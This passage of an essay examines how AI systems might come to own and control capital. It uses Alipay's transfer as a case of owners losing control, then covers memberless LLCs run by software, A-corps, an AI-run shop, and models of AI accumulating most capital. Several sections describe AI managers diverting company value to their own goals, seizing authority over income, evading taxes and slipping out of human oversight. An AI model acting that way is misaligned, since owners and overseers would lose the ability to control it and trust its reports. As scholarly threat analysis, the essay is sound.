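Ma owned 80% of the buyer, and a colleague, Xie Shihuang, owned the rest. The buyer paid about $50 million, and an Alibaba subsidiary lent Ma and Xie more than twice that amount to put into the buyer. The price hardly mattered while the contracts lasted, because Alibaba still controlled Alipay and counted its profits, so even such generous terms made sense. The loss to Yahoo and SoftBank came in early 2011, when the contracts ended and the price stayed the same.

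### The board and the license

Yahoo (2011) complained that Alibaba's board and shareholders had neither known of the transfer nor approved it. Alibaba replied that the board had discussed the coming license rules for three years and had heard in July 2009 that most of Alipay had Chinese owners. The board had only four directors, including Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang and SoftBank's founder Masayoshi Son. A law professor quoted in FashionNetwork's *Yahoo battle with China's Alibaba intensifies* found it impossible to believe that a director from Yahoo would have heard about the ownership change without objecting.

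Both companies may have been telling the truth about different events. In its complaint, Yahoo named the sale of August 2010 and the removal of Alipay from Alibaba's accounts in 2011, but not the sale of June 2009, which is the one Alibaba said it had reported. A director could reasonably have accepted that first sale because the contracts still protected Alibaba. The settlement partly supports Yahoo's account, since it required the board to ratify every step as if the directors had approved it beforehand. The directors probably would not have needed to do this if they had already voted on every step, although lawyers sometimes add such clauses just to remove doubt.

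Alibaba defended the transfer by saying that Alipay needed a license from China's central bank to keep operating. Payment companies with foreign investors needed special approval from the government. According to Marbridge Daily, Alipay's finance chief said officials had demanded a declaration that no foreigner had a stake. That declaration would have been hard to sign while a Cayman Islands company controlled Alipay by contract.

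However, the rules did not ban foreign owners outright. According to Alibaba's *Form F-1* (2014), the prospectus for its New York listing, the rules left foreign ownership to later regulations, which did not yet exist when the central bank issued the first licenses. Alibaba's managers themselves decided that Alipay had to be wholly Chinese-owned. The need for a license also does not explain why Alibaba received so little for Alipay. Two months after Alipay got its license, its owners agreed to pay much more, and Alipay was still in business in 2014.

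### Where the owners could have sued

The parties to the control contracts were Ma, Xie and two Chinese companies, so a dispute would presumably have gone to a Chinese court or arbitrator. Chinese officials had just asked for an assurance that foreigners had no stake in Alipay. The company with the right to sue was an Alibaba subsidiary, which Ma ran. It had agreed to end the contracts, so there may not have been a breach.

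Yahoo could instead have sued Ma for breaching his duties as a director, probably in the Cayman Islands, where Alibaba is registered. In *Form F-1*, Alibaba warned future shareholders that suing the company or its managers in the Cayman Islands or China might be "difficult or impossible". Even shareholders who won might be unable to collect.

### What the settlement paid

Under the settlement, Alibaba would receive 37.5% of Alipay's value if Alipay went public or was sold, but no less than $2 billion and no more than $6 billion. The table shows what this meant for Yahoo, assuming it kept its 43% stake in Alibaba.

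| Value of Alipay | Payment to Alibaba | Yahoo's part of the payment | Yahoo's part of Alipay without the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $16 billion | $6 billion | $2.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| $100 billion | $6 billion | $2.6 billion | $43 billion |

Under the cap, Alipay's new owners would keep nearly all of any growth beyond $16 billion, although the payment could rise somewhat if six years passed without a listing or sale. Womack (2011) also noted in *Alibaba settles row with Yahoo and Softbank* that the deal left Yahoo and SoftBank with less access to Alipay's growth.

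Until Alipay was listed or sold, it would pay Alibaba 49.9% of its pre-tax profit and process Alibaba's payments on favorable terms. After costs, the profit share brought Alibaba 27 million yuan in the year to March 2012 and 633 million yuan (about $102 million) in the last nine months of 2013.

The settlement was also much easier to enforce than the old contracts. New York law governed it, and disputes would go to arbitration in Singapore. Directors chosen by Yahoo and SoftBank would decide whether Alibaba enforced its rights, so Ma could not waive them himself. Ma and Joseph Tsai, another Alibaba executive, pledged 50 million of their Alibaba shares as security. At the $15.50 per share that new investors paid in 2012, these were worth $775 million. That would have covered the $500 million that Alibaba was due in any case after seven years, but not the $2 billion minimum.

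### Why the owners recovered anything

Ma stood to gain a lot if Alipay's new parent paid Alibaba little for it. He owned 80% of the parent in 2011 and 8.9% of Alibaba at the end of 2013. With stakes of that size, each dollar of value that moved from Alibaba to the parent would cost him about 9 cents and bring him 80 cents.

But Alibaba needed foreign money. During the dispute, elEconomista's *Alibaba says board told of Alipay deal in 2009* reported that Alibaba wanted to buy back Yahoo's shares. It could not pay for them alone. In September 2012, Alibaba bought half of Yahoo's stake for $7.1 billion, after raising $2.6 billion from new shareholders and $1.3 billion from preference shares. It listed in New York two years later. Investors would have paid less for Alibaba if its chief executive had just taken a valuable business from the previous investors and given them nothing.

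Before the listing, Ma also promised to reduce his economic interest in Alipay's parent until it was no larger than his interest in Alibaba. With equal stakes, he would gain nothing by moving value from one company to the other. The timing suggests he wanted to reassure investors who were about to buy shares.

Yahoo's bargaining position was weaker than its stake suggests. Yahoo and SoftBank owned almost three quarters of Alibaba but had only two of the four board seats. Ma also controlled Alipay, the payment service that Alibaba's main shopping site, Taobao, depended on. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought this would give him more leverage if Yahoo tried to sell its stake. Yahoo was also under pressure because its share price fell 13% in the two weeks after it disclosed the transfer, according to AP's *China grants Alibaba payment system license* (2011). But Ma could not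 buy Yahoo out without its consent, and damaging Taobao would have hurt him, since he owned part of Alibaba and Alipay needed Taobao's business.

Ma's reputation mattered too, mostly because he would soon ask other investors for money. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. Yahoo already mentioned talks about the terms in its first disclosure, so Ma may have intended to pay something from the start.

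If Alibaba had been able to fund itself entirely from its own profits, it would not have needed foreign capital, and a good reputation among investors would have lost most of its value. Yahoo would still have had its shares and votes, but Ma would have had less reason to bargain for them. He would still have had some reason to protect Alibaba because he owned part of it, and Alipay would still have needed Taobao as a customer. But Ma ran both Alibaba and Alipay, so Yahoo could not have threatened to withdraw Taobao's business from Alipay without first taking control of Alibaba.

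Even when Alibaba needed money, investors got better protection for their money than for their votes. The buyers of the $2.6 billion of shares agreed to vote as Ma asked if a large shareholder tried to gain the power to change management. Yahoo and SoftBank agreed to keep their combined votes below 50%. When Alibaba listed, a partnership of managers got the exclusive right to nominate most of the board, and changing that rule would take 95% of the votes cast. Ma and Tsai had about 12.5% of the shares before the listing, more than enough to block a change.

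Yahoo still did very well as an investor. According to Tech Monitor, it paid a little over $1 billion and handed over its Chinese business for its stake in Alibaba in 2005. It later sold half of that stake for $7.1 billion.

### Owners who know too little

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the general problem, known as the separation of ownership and control, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest US companies outside finance and classified 44% as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder had a large enough stake to take charge.

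Small shareholders have little reason to watch managers. Suppose a manager is about to waste $100 million, and a saver who owns 0.01% of the company could prevent it by spending $50,000 on an investigation. The saver's share of the loss is only $10,000, so doing nothing is cheaper, even though the investigation would save the shareholders as a group $100 million. Savers in index funds have even less reason to watch managers, because they own a tiny part of each of hundreds of companies.

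Millidge's fifth reason for expecting owners to lose influence is a version of this argument. Managers know their company from the inside and think about it all day, while investors divide their attention among many companies and can at best prevent the worst abuses. Millidge expects this gap to widen if the managers are AI systems that work faster and know more than the owners.

Yahoo and SoftBank were large shareholders with directors on Alibaba's board. They still learned only after the fact that the contracts had ended, which suggests that managers' better information can be a problem even for large owners. Their size probably helped them afterward. If thousands of savers had owned those shares, each would have had to decide whether a lawsuit in the Cayman Islands was worth the cost.

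### What keeps managers in check

Managers do face limits, and courts can impose some of them. In 2011, the year of the Alipay settlement, a Delaware court found in a similar case of self-dealing that the mining company Southern Peru had overpaid for a business it bought from its controlling shareholder, Grupo México. The court ordered Grupo México to pay about $2 billion, including interest, and a higher court upheld the decision. A small shareholder could bring a case like this because Delaware lets shareholders sue on a company's behalf and lawyers can take their fee from the money recovered.

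Takeovers are another check on managers. If bad management pushes down a company's share price, an outsider can buy the company cheaply and replace the managers. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied US states that had made hostile takeovers harder. Protected managers paid higher wages, opened fewer new plants and closed fewer old ones, and productivity and profits fell. Other researchers dispute how much of this the laws caused, since companies also had other defenses. A takeover also requires shares that carry enough votes. Alibaba's partnership made a hostile takeover nearly impossible, and the founders' special share has much the same effect at Anthropic.

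Disclosure rules helped in the Alipay case. Yahoo had to report on its investments to its shareholders, so the transfer became public within six weeks of Alibaba notifying Yahoo. Yahoo also had to publish the settlement, which let later investors see what Alibaba was due. But as a foreign company, Alibaba was exempt from some of the New York exchange's rules, including the one requiring a majority of independent directors. It had first hoped to list in Hong Kong, but the exchange there would not accept the partnership's power over the board. Hong Kong relaxed its rules on unequal voting rights in 2018, after losing the listing to New York.

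A company that never needs to sell shares can avoid listing rules by staying private. Judges would still have power over its managers, as long as the state enforced court rulings and the owners found out in time that they had grounds to sue.

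## Companies run by AI systems

Yahoo recovered part of Alipay's value because it owned shares in Alibaba and could put pressure on Jack Ma. If a company had no owners, nobody could demand its profits. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that anyone in the United States can create such a company under existing law and leave software in charge of it.

### A company with no members

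Bayern's method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common US form of business. The owners of an LLC, known as members, risk only what they put into it. They set its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
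3. The founder transfers the software's machines and any relevant intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves the LLC.

The LLC can still buy a house, sign contracts and sue, because the law treats it as a person. Under the operating agreement, the software's output counts as the company's decisions, and no human has an owner's claim on the profits. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated. It could broker cloud storage, with a lawyer on retainer so that the company doesn't lose lawsuits by failing to respond. The state can regulate, sue or dissolve the company as it can any other LLC.

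Bitcoin led Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, to point out that software could control money without having any legal claim to it. Bank accounts are in the name of a person or a company, but anyone who has the private key to some bitcoins, a kind of secret password, can spend them, and software can hold a key too. If a thief copied the key, an LLC could go to court, but the software could not.

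Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objected mainly to the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Scherer also thought courts would reject a company with no humans in it as absurd.

Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that some of those rules allow for LLCs without members. New York normally dissolves an LLC that has no members, but it makes exceptions. Virginia lets an LLC form without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. A model statute that several states have adopted gives a memberless LLC 90 days to find a member, and Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even dissolution only begins the winding up of the LLC, which can take years.

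Bayern seems right about the definitions, but the examples are less helpful on whether a memberless LLC is absurd. Provisions like Virginia's exist largely for "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. They show that legislators accepted an LLC with no members yet, but not that they accepted one that trades forever without any.

A court might still hesitate to undo what such a company had done. Bayern imagines a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot is behind the purchase and sue. It isn't clear what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepts that Bayern's method works but warns that human survival may depend on stopping such companies.

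Bayern proposes other methods in case courts insist that an LLC have members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each LLC is the other's only member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the software's decisions would stand. Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with thousands of powerless members really differs from one with none. Only one state would need to allow such companies, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it is registered.

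### Firms that own each other

Ordinary corporations could also escape human control, without any software. Iwai (1999), in *Persons, Things and Corporations*, points out that a corporation is legally both a person and a thing. It owns its factories as a person, so a shareholder who takes a product from one of them is stealing, but the shareholders own the corporation itself as a thing. Since a corporation can own things, it could in principle own itself.

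Many countries block the direct route, either by forbidding companies to buy back their own shares or by taking away those shares' votes. Two companies could instead each own most of the other. Some countries limit this too. When Iwai wrote, a Japanese bank could own no more than 5% of another domestic company. A larger group can get around such limits. If n companies each own a fraction s of every other company in the group, then

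fraction of each company's shares held within the group = (n − 1) × s

If twelve companies each own 5% of every other company in the group, the other eleven together own 55% of each company. With 1% stakes, 52 companies are enough for the others to own 51% of each. In either case, the group can outvote all its human shareholders.

Those shareholders would lose control of the companies but keep their claim to dividends. Suppose the twelve companies pay a total of $100 in dividends. Outside shareholders, who own 45% of each company, get $45, and the other $55 goes back to the group. If the companies pay that out as well, outside shareholders get another $24.75, and so on until they have received the whole $100. All dividends that leave the group therefore go to outside shareholders, but they don't have enough votes to make the companies pay any.

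Iwai considered Japan the closest real example of self-owning corporate groups. Japanese companies held large stakes in each other, which protected their managers from takeovers. According to a VoxEU column, these mutual holdings shrank after governance reforms about a decade ago, though one-way stakes between companies replaced them. Iwai acknowledges that a self-owning group still needs humans to act for it, and in Japan these were managers with families, salaries and reputations. If AI systems did the managers' jobs, the group could have neither human owners nor human managers.

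### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars and philosophers Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose companies that AI systems run but humans always own. They begin with the problem of identifying who is responsible when an AI agent does harm. In their example, someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' AI systems. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because some of these systems used a defense contractor's network without permission. Several of the systems have since shut down, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

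Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A public registry would record its human owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the registry showed it. The registry would also hold a public key, which would let anyone check that an action came from the A-corp. The owner would give the matching private key to an AI manager, which could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A purchase above the limit would fail.

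A victim could then sue the A-corp and trace it to a person. If the owner had put in $50,000 and the A-corp caused $200,000 of damage, the owner would normally lose only the $50,000. A court could make the owner pay more if, for example, the owner had ordered the wrongdoing or left the company with too little money for its risks.

Arbel and colleagues also expect the threat of losing money to influence the AI systems themselves, whether or not they are conscious. An AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that loses its assets in court can't pay for computing power. An AI manager would therefore avoid lawsuits and share its key only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would pursue a consistent set of goals, generally those of its top AI managers.

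That last prediction is worrying for human owners, because the managers' goals may differ from theirs. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe. They answer that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps a few AI companies may well collect them. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, who may respond by working less. Humans would also still vote, and could ban AI systems from critical industries or limit the size of A-corps that lack a good record.

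These answers are mostly about what governments could do, so they depend on governments remaining willing and able to do it. The comparison with a few AI companies is about which humans get rich, not whether humans as a group would keep their share.

Arbel and colleagues address the human share more directly in a footnote. If an AI manager wants to spend company money on its own goals, the owner could refuse, take out all the assets as dividends and close the company. But if the company is doing well, they think the owner might rationally offer the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the company's assets as it likes.

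Suppose a company earns $100 million a year under an AI manager that gets nothing, and $130 million under one that may spend $10 million on its own projects. The owners are $20 million better off with the second manager. The registry would still list the company as entirely human-owned, but the AI would decide how to spend almost 8% of its earnings, leaving a smaller share for the owners.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps for anything economically significant, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials. Since every A-corp must have a human owner, such a law would leave little room for Bayern's memberless companies. A voluntary registry would still leave room for them, because anyone could choose not to register.

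### What people have tried

The best-documented trial of an AI-run business is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the technology firm Andon Labs opened in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the shop's owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna also chooses the products, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human employees greet customers and restock the shelves.

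The early results were poor. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need, including the candle order that gave Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) its title. *When an AI agent opens a new store*, an early account for shopkeepers, put total revenue at only $2,000 before costs. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. One founder, Backlund, said that Luna could do each task individually but might lack something more strategic.

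In an earlier trial, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an AI agent order stock and set prices for a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people quickly manipulated it. An owner who leaves an agent unsupervised can therefore lose money to customers even if the agent has no goals of its own.

These trials are small, and a shop that struggled in its first weeks is a poor guide to what later AI models can do. They are more informative about how people divide ownership and control. Humans provided the money and the lease for Andon Market, although its website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". Luna is closer to a chief executive with no salary and no shares, the arrangement Tom Davidson expects owners to choose.

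### What the law allows

Michalski's *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) summarizes the traditional legal position that robots are property and can't be sued. It follows that they can't own property in their own name either. Some US states have written part of this into law. Idaho denied AI personhood by law in 2022, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024.

Such laws may not stop a memberless company, because the legal person in Bayern's method is the LLC. The software owns nothing and has no rights. It only produces the decisions that the operating agreement requires the company to follow. To prevent such companies, a legislature would have to change its company law, for example by requiring every LLC to have a human owner with real power over the company.

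Wyoming and Tennessee have moved in the other direction by recognizing decentralized autonomous organizations, which are groups that govern themselves through software, often on the same kind of network as bitcoin. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. These organizations can have human members, so recognizing them is not the same as letting AI own companies. But states compete for company registrations, and one state's ban does little if companies can register in another.

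### Whether competition favors AI ownership

Bayern's four steps support Davidson's argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that competition gives owners no reason to give their companies away. A founder trying to get rich would not hand over valuable property, as the third step requires, and then give up any claim to what it earns, as the fourth requires.

People might set up companies without owners for other reasons. Bayern suggests a company that uses software to award grants, for example to people who prove theorems, because its founders want to prevent anyone from interfering. Davidson accepts that people may come to feel sympathy for AI systems and let them own property. Even a few companies without owners could matter in the long run, since they can reinvest everything they earn. But if AI wages fell to running costs, as Davidson expects, AI systems would have nothing to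 save. A commenter objected that by the same reasoning corporations could never grow, yet some earn more than they spend and build lasting advantages.

The salary in Arbel and colleagues' footnote challenges Davidson more directly, because it gives owners a selfish reason to let AI systems have money. That reason exists only if AI managers have goals of their own and perform better when they can pursue them. If a developer can sell an equally good manager without such goals, the owner will keep the extra $10 million. Luna received no such salary, but one small shop is little evidence of what owners would do if paying an AI made a large company more profitable.

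The other challenge to Davidson is that an owner who can't follow a company's decisions may have only a nominal claim to its profits. Bayern's legal examples help distinguish a nominal claim from a real one. A founder who stays on as an LLC's only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's gains, but one of the 1,000 strangers can't. Davidson's owner has the same legal power as the founder but may not know when to use it.

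Owners can judge an AI manager by comparing its company's payouts with those of similar companies, without understanding every decision. If ten similar companies each have $1 billion of assets, and nine pay their owners $50 million a year while the tenth pays $20 million, the tenth company's owners have a good reason to replace its manager. The comparison fails if all ten managers hold back the same amount, which could happen if they are copies of the same AI model. It also fails if a manager can explain the low payout as an investment that will pay off in twenty years.

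Davidson describes an extreme version of this failure while trying to make the best case for the opposing side. In this scenario, people can stay competitive only by using AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own purposes. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but doubts it would become so extreme, partly because humans would notice and use trustworthy AI systems to fix the problem. One reply is that trustworthy systems might perform much worse, in which case competition would push owners toward untrustworthy ones even if everyone knew the risk.

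Alipay's transfer is some evidence for the nominal-claim view, although the managers there were human and the owners recovered some of the value once they found out. Andon Market doesn't test this view, because its owners can walk in and count the stock. A useful test would need a company too complicated for its owners to check, and an independent way to measure how much it could have paid them.

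Davidson also discusses companies that consist only of AI systems and that own property, make profits and lobby the government. Davidson is more cautious about these companies, and would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that the systems were deeply aligned with human interests. A human owner can at least ask a court to close the company, although that power is of little use if the owner never learns of a reason to use it. A memberless company has no owner who could make that request.

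## Two models in which AI systems own capital

An AI system that can hold assets, whether through a company without members or with a human owner's consent, can also save and invest. If AI systems came to own most capital, humans could lose their income as owners as well as their wages. Economists have modeled two versions of this future. In one, AI systems own everything and people live on the proceeds of a tax, and in the other, AI systems and people both build up capital.

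### Living on a tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages of an AI economy in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. At first, machines take over the work but people still do most of the consuming, so a government can raise money by taxing what people buy. Later, AI systems also use up a growing part of what the economy produces for purposes unrelated to human consumption, and that tax then misses most of the economy.

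The model of the later stage has one AI entity, which owns all the capital K, and a typical human, who owns none. Gross output each year is A × K, where A includes both new production and the capital that survives the year. The AI entity spends part of this output on its own goals, which do nothing for people and which the government cannot tax. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest and gives it to people, who consume all of it. Whatever remains becomes next year's capital.

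The AI entity gives spending next year a weight of γ, which is below 1, relative to spending this year. Korinek and Lockwood assume logarithmic utility, so a 1% increase in spending is worth the same to the AI however much it already spends. The AI then spends a fraction 1 − γ of gross output on its own goals, whatever the tax rate. A higher tax gives it a reason to spend more now, because reinvesting earns less, and an equally strong reason to save more, because it will be poorer later.

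Human consumption in any year is therefore

c = τ × γ × A × K

so people consume a fraction τγ of gross output. Capital grows by a factor of (1 − τ) × γ × A each year. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, since a bigger harvest now means a smaller tree later. If people also have logarithmic utility and give next year's consumption a weight of β, their lifetime utility, leaving out everything that does not depend on the tax, is

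ln τ ÷ (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking more every year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. Utility is highest where a slightly higher tax adds as much to the first term as it subtracts from the second, which means (1 − β) ÷ τ = β ÷ (1 − τ). The best rate is then

τ = 1 − β

With β at 0.96, the rate is 4%. It depends only on how patient people are, not on how productive the capital is or how much the AI spends on itself.

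The rate is about 11% in a variant of the model where people are less willing to accept low consumption now in return for high consumption later. (Their elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures this willingness, is 0.5 instead of 1.) Since fast growth will make them richer anyway, they prefer to harvest more in the meantime. Korinek and Lockwood consider elasticities below 1 the most realistic.

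The table shows one year under each rate, starting with 100 units of capital. It uses the growth factor from the variant (γA = 1.2) and assumes that γ is 0.96, so gross output is 125.

| | 4% tax | 10.6% tax |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own spending | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Human consumption | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Next year's capital | 115.2 | 107.3 |

A 4% tax takes much more than 4% of new production because it falls on existing capital as well as the year's gains. People get only 3.84% of gross output under this tax, but 100 of the 125 units of gross output are capital that already existed. They get 19% of the 25 units of new production, compared with about half under the higher tax. For comparison, American consumers now buy about two thirds of output. The lower tax leaves more capital to grow, so after about 14 years it gives people more to consume than the higher tax does.

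People in this model own nothing, but their share of output never shrinks and their consumption grows every year. Their only income comes from the tax, so they can remain customers only as long as someone collects it.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI beyond human control would allow people to tax it. Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much if humans were not in charge, but sees little difficulty if they are, because most governments already tax profits, dividends and capital gains despite economists' objections. I think the model's most serious gap is that its AI entity takes any tax rate as given and never lobbies, hides assets or refuses to pay.

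Even a law-abiding AI could avoid much of the tax. Its own spending is exempt, so it would gain by labeling investment as spending. If it did this with half of the 120 units left after its real spending, people would get 2.4 units instead of 4.8. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building the tax on the corporate income tax, which already applies to taxpayers that are not human. But current rules let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return that the new tax would have to cover.

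### Human owners who want nothing more

The same model can describe an economy that humans own entirely. Korinek and Lockwood note that a few people might own the AI industry and already consume nearly all they want. Almost all the returns would then go into more capital, as they do when an AI owns the capital.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. The wealthy owners of the nets and ladders eat ten of each a day and want no more. If their income doubles, they eat no more than before, and the extra income can only go into more nets and ladders or sit idle. A tax on fish and coconuts would therefore raise no more from them than it did before. To share the gains, the government would have to tax the nets and ladders, or the income from them.

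The human-owned fraction in the ownership argument is 100% in this economy and zero in the one the AI entity owns. Most people's consumption depends on the same tax in both, so human ownership by itself does little to keep humans as customers if the owners are few and have stopped buying. The two economies still differ politically, because human owners can give their wealth away, leave it to heirs who like to spend, or lose an election to people who want to tax them.

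Korinek and Lockwood also apply the model to an AI that a government or charity runs for people's benefit. Such an AI has no goals of its own to spend on, so it would give people 4% of gross output, or 5 units in the example, and reinvest the other 120. People would get only slightly more in the first year than under the 4% tax, but capital would grow by 20% a year instead of 15.2%. After 20 years, people would consume more than twice as much as under the tax.

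### An AI economy beside a human one

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider a "dual human–TAI economy", where TAI (transformative AI) can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their framework, every machine needs a human or an AI to run it. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, software is plentiful because it can be copied to any suitable hardware. Machines such as computers and robots are then the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns them.

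At first, human-owned companies collect the income from AI. In the dual economy, AI systems later manage that income themselves, either because companies give them the authority in order to compete or because the AI systems seize it. The AI systems respect human property and buy machines, while people keep accumulating them too. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI-owned fraction of capital to rise toward 100%, while the human economy continues but stays "relatively stagnant".

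They don't estimate how long this would take, but a simple example gives an idea. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital and their capital grows ten percentage points a year faster than human capital, with continuous compounding. After t years,

AI capital ÷ human capital = (1 ÷ 99) × e^(0.1 × t)

AI systems own half of all capital after about 46 years, 90% after 68 and 99% after 92. The next table shows how long they take to reach half from different starting points.

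| Growth advantage per year | Starting with 1% | Starting with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 46 years | 92 years |
| 5 points | 92 years | 184 years |
| 1 point | 460 years | 921 years |

Making the starting stake a hundred times smaller only doubles the wait, so limiting what AI systems own at first gives little protection if they keep a large growth advantage. Without a growth advantage, their share stays at 1%.

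Humans need not become poor as their share of capital falls. If their capital grows by 5% a year, it is about ten times its original size when AI systems own half of all capital, and about a hundred times when humans own only 1%. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' definition of relative disempowerment.

The dual economy model is weakest in explaining why AI-owned capital grows faster than human-owned capital. Growiec and colleagues argue that human thinking becomes a negligible part of the thinking that runs the machines. That explains why wages stop mattering, but not why the stock of human-owned machines should grow more slowly. A person who owns a robot factory could let an AI run it and earn the same return as an AI owner. In the model, the human economy falls behind because it relies on human thinking and uses AI at most as a tool. This could describe people who don't trust advanced AI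 with their property or can't get access to it, but not the owners in Tom Davidson's argument, who let AI systems make as much money for them as possible.

Human consumption could also create the gap. If all capital earns 20% a year, AI-owned capital grows by 20% when AI systems reinvest everything, while human-owned capital grows by only 10% when people spend half of their income. Humans' share of capital then shrinks because they are customers, and owners who bought nothing would keep pace with the AI systems. The gap narrows if AI systems spend on goals of their own, as in Korinek and Lockwood's model.

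Growiec and colleagues add that inequality among humans might decline in this economy, because the largest returns would no longer go to any human. When they measure inequality within a country, they treat AI owners like foreign owners, since either way the income leaves the domestic population. That works for measuring inequality, but a foreign owner, unlike an AI owner, is still a human customer.

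### Whether AI systems could save anything

AI systems that start without capital have no investment returns to reinvest, and Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects copying to keep their wages too low for them to save any. Suppose an AI system costs $1 an hour to run and earns $3. Anyone with access to the same software can run another copy and charge $2.90, and someone else can then charge $2.80. Copies multiply until the pay is close to $1, all of which goes to the owners of the computers that the AI rents, so it saves nothing. Davidson calls this Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to push human wages down to subsistence.

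The framework of Growiec and colleagues supports part of this argument. In the long run, the share of income that goes to AI software falls to zero, as labor's does, because software is so plentiful. An AI system therefore needs to own machines to have much income.

The commenter who replied that some corporations grow anyway said their advantages can last because a large company may have lower costs and some products become more useful as more people use them. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably won't fall all the way to running costs, but expects them to come close.

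Low average wages would not rule out a few large AI fortunes. If 999 out of 1,000 AI-run businesses break even and the other keeps $1 million and reinvests it at a 20% annual return, it has about $9 billion after 50 years. Its share of the economy grows only if other capital grows more slowly.

Another objection was that subsistence wages don't help anyone outside the economy. By Davidson's logic, the commenter wrote, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans as long as humans kept multiplying until they were poor. Davidson answered that the human economy provides nothing for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would still produce goods for people. That is true only if people have money to buy those goods, so the answer relies on their capital income.

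An AI system that earns a surplus also does not necessarily keep it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models AI as "artificial labour", which does people's work but can be owned and accumulated like capital. Its income is a source of saving. If a human owns the system that earns $3 an hour and costs $1, the human can save the $2 surplus and the AI gets nothing.

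Davidson is therefore right if AI systems are interchangeable, so that competition removes the surplus, or if human owners collect it. The commenter is right if some AI systems have an advantage that others can't copy and can keep the income from it. Growiec and colleagues think AI's share of income could rise sharply for a time before a shortage of machines brings it down, so the best opportunity for AI systems may come early. At present, human-owned companies would receive that income, but Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let an AI manager keep some of it in return for better results.

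There is some evidence that AI agents would acquire resources if they could. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) put agents in environments with limited resources, where they needed energy to keep running. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced things of value, traded, gave each other temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. But the experimenters had built an environment that made acquiring resources useful and possible. The results are weak evidence about whether human owners would let AI systems keep their earnings.

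Davidson's second safeguard is to tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. In the example where AI capital grows by 20% a year and human capital by 10%, a 50% tax cuts AI growth to 10%. AI systems that start with 1% of capital then keep that share, even before people receive any of the revenue.

A smaller tax could also work, depending on what people do with the money. Suppose AI capital has its ten-point advantage and the government takes 4% of that capital each year. If people spend the revenue, AI systems own half of all capital after about 77 years instead of 46. If people invest all of it, the AI share levels off at 60%, because the revenue adds enough to people's capital for it to grow as fast as AI capital.

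The commenter who raised the example of companies thought taxing AI systems would be about as hard as taxing corporations, which have many ways to rearrange their income. A government that depends on human owners for 99% of its economy is in a good position to tax the AI systems that account for the other 1%. But once AI systems own most of the capital, Weinzierl's question about why they would pay is much harder to answer.

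### Land, energy and raw materials

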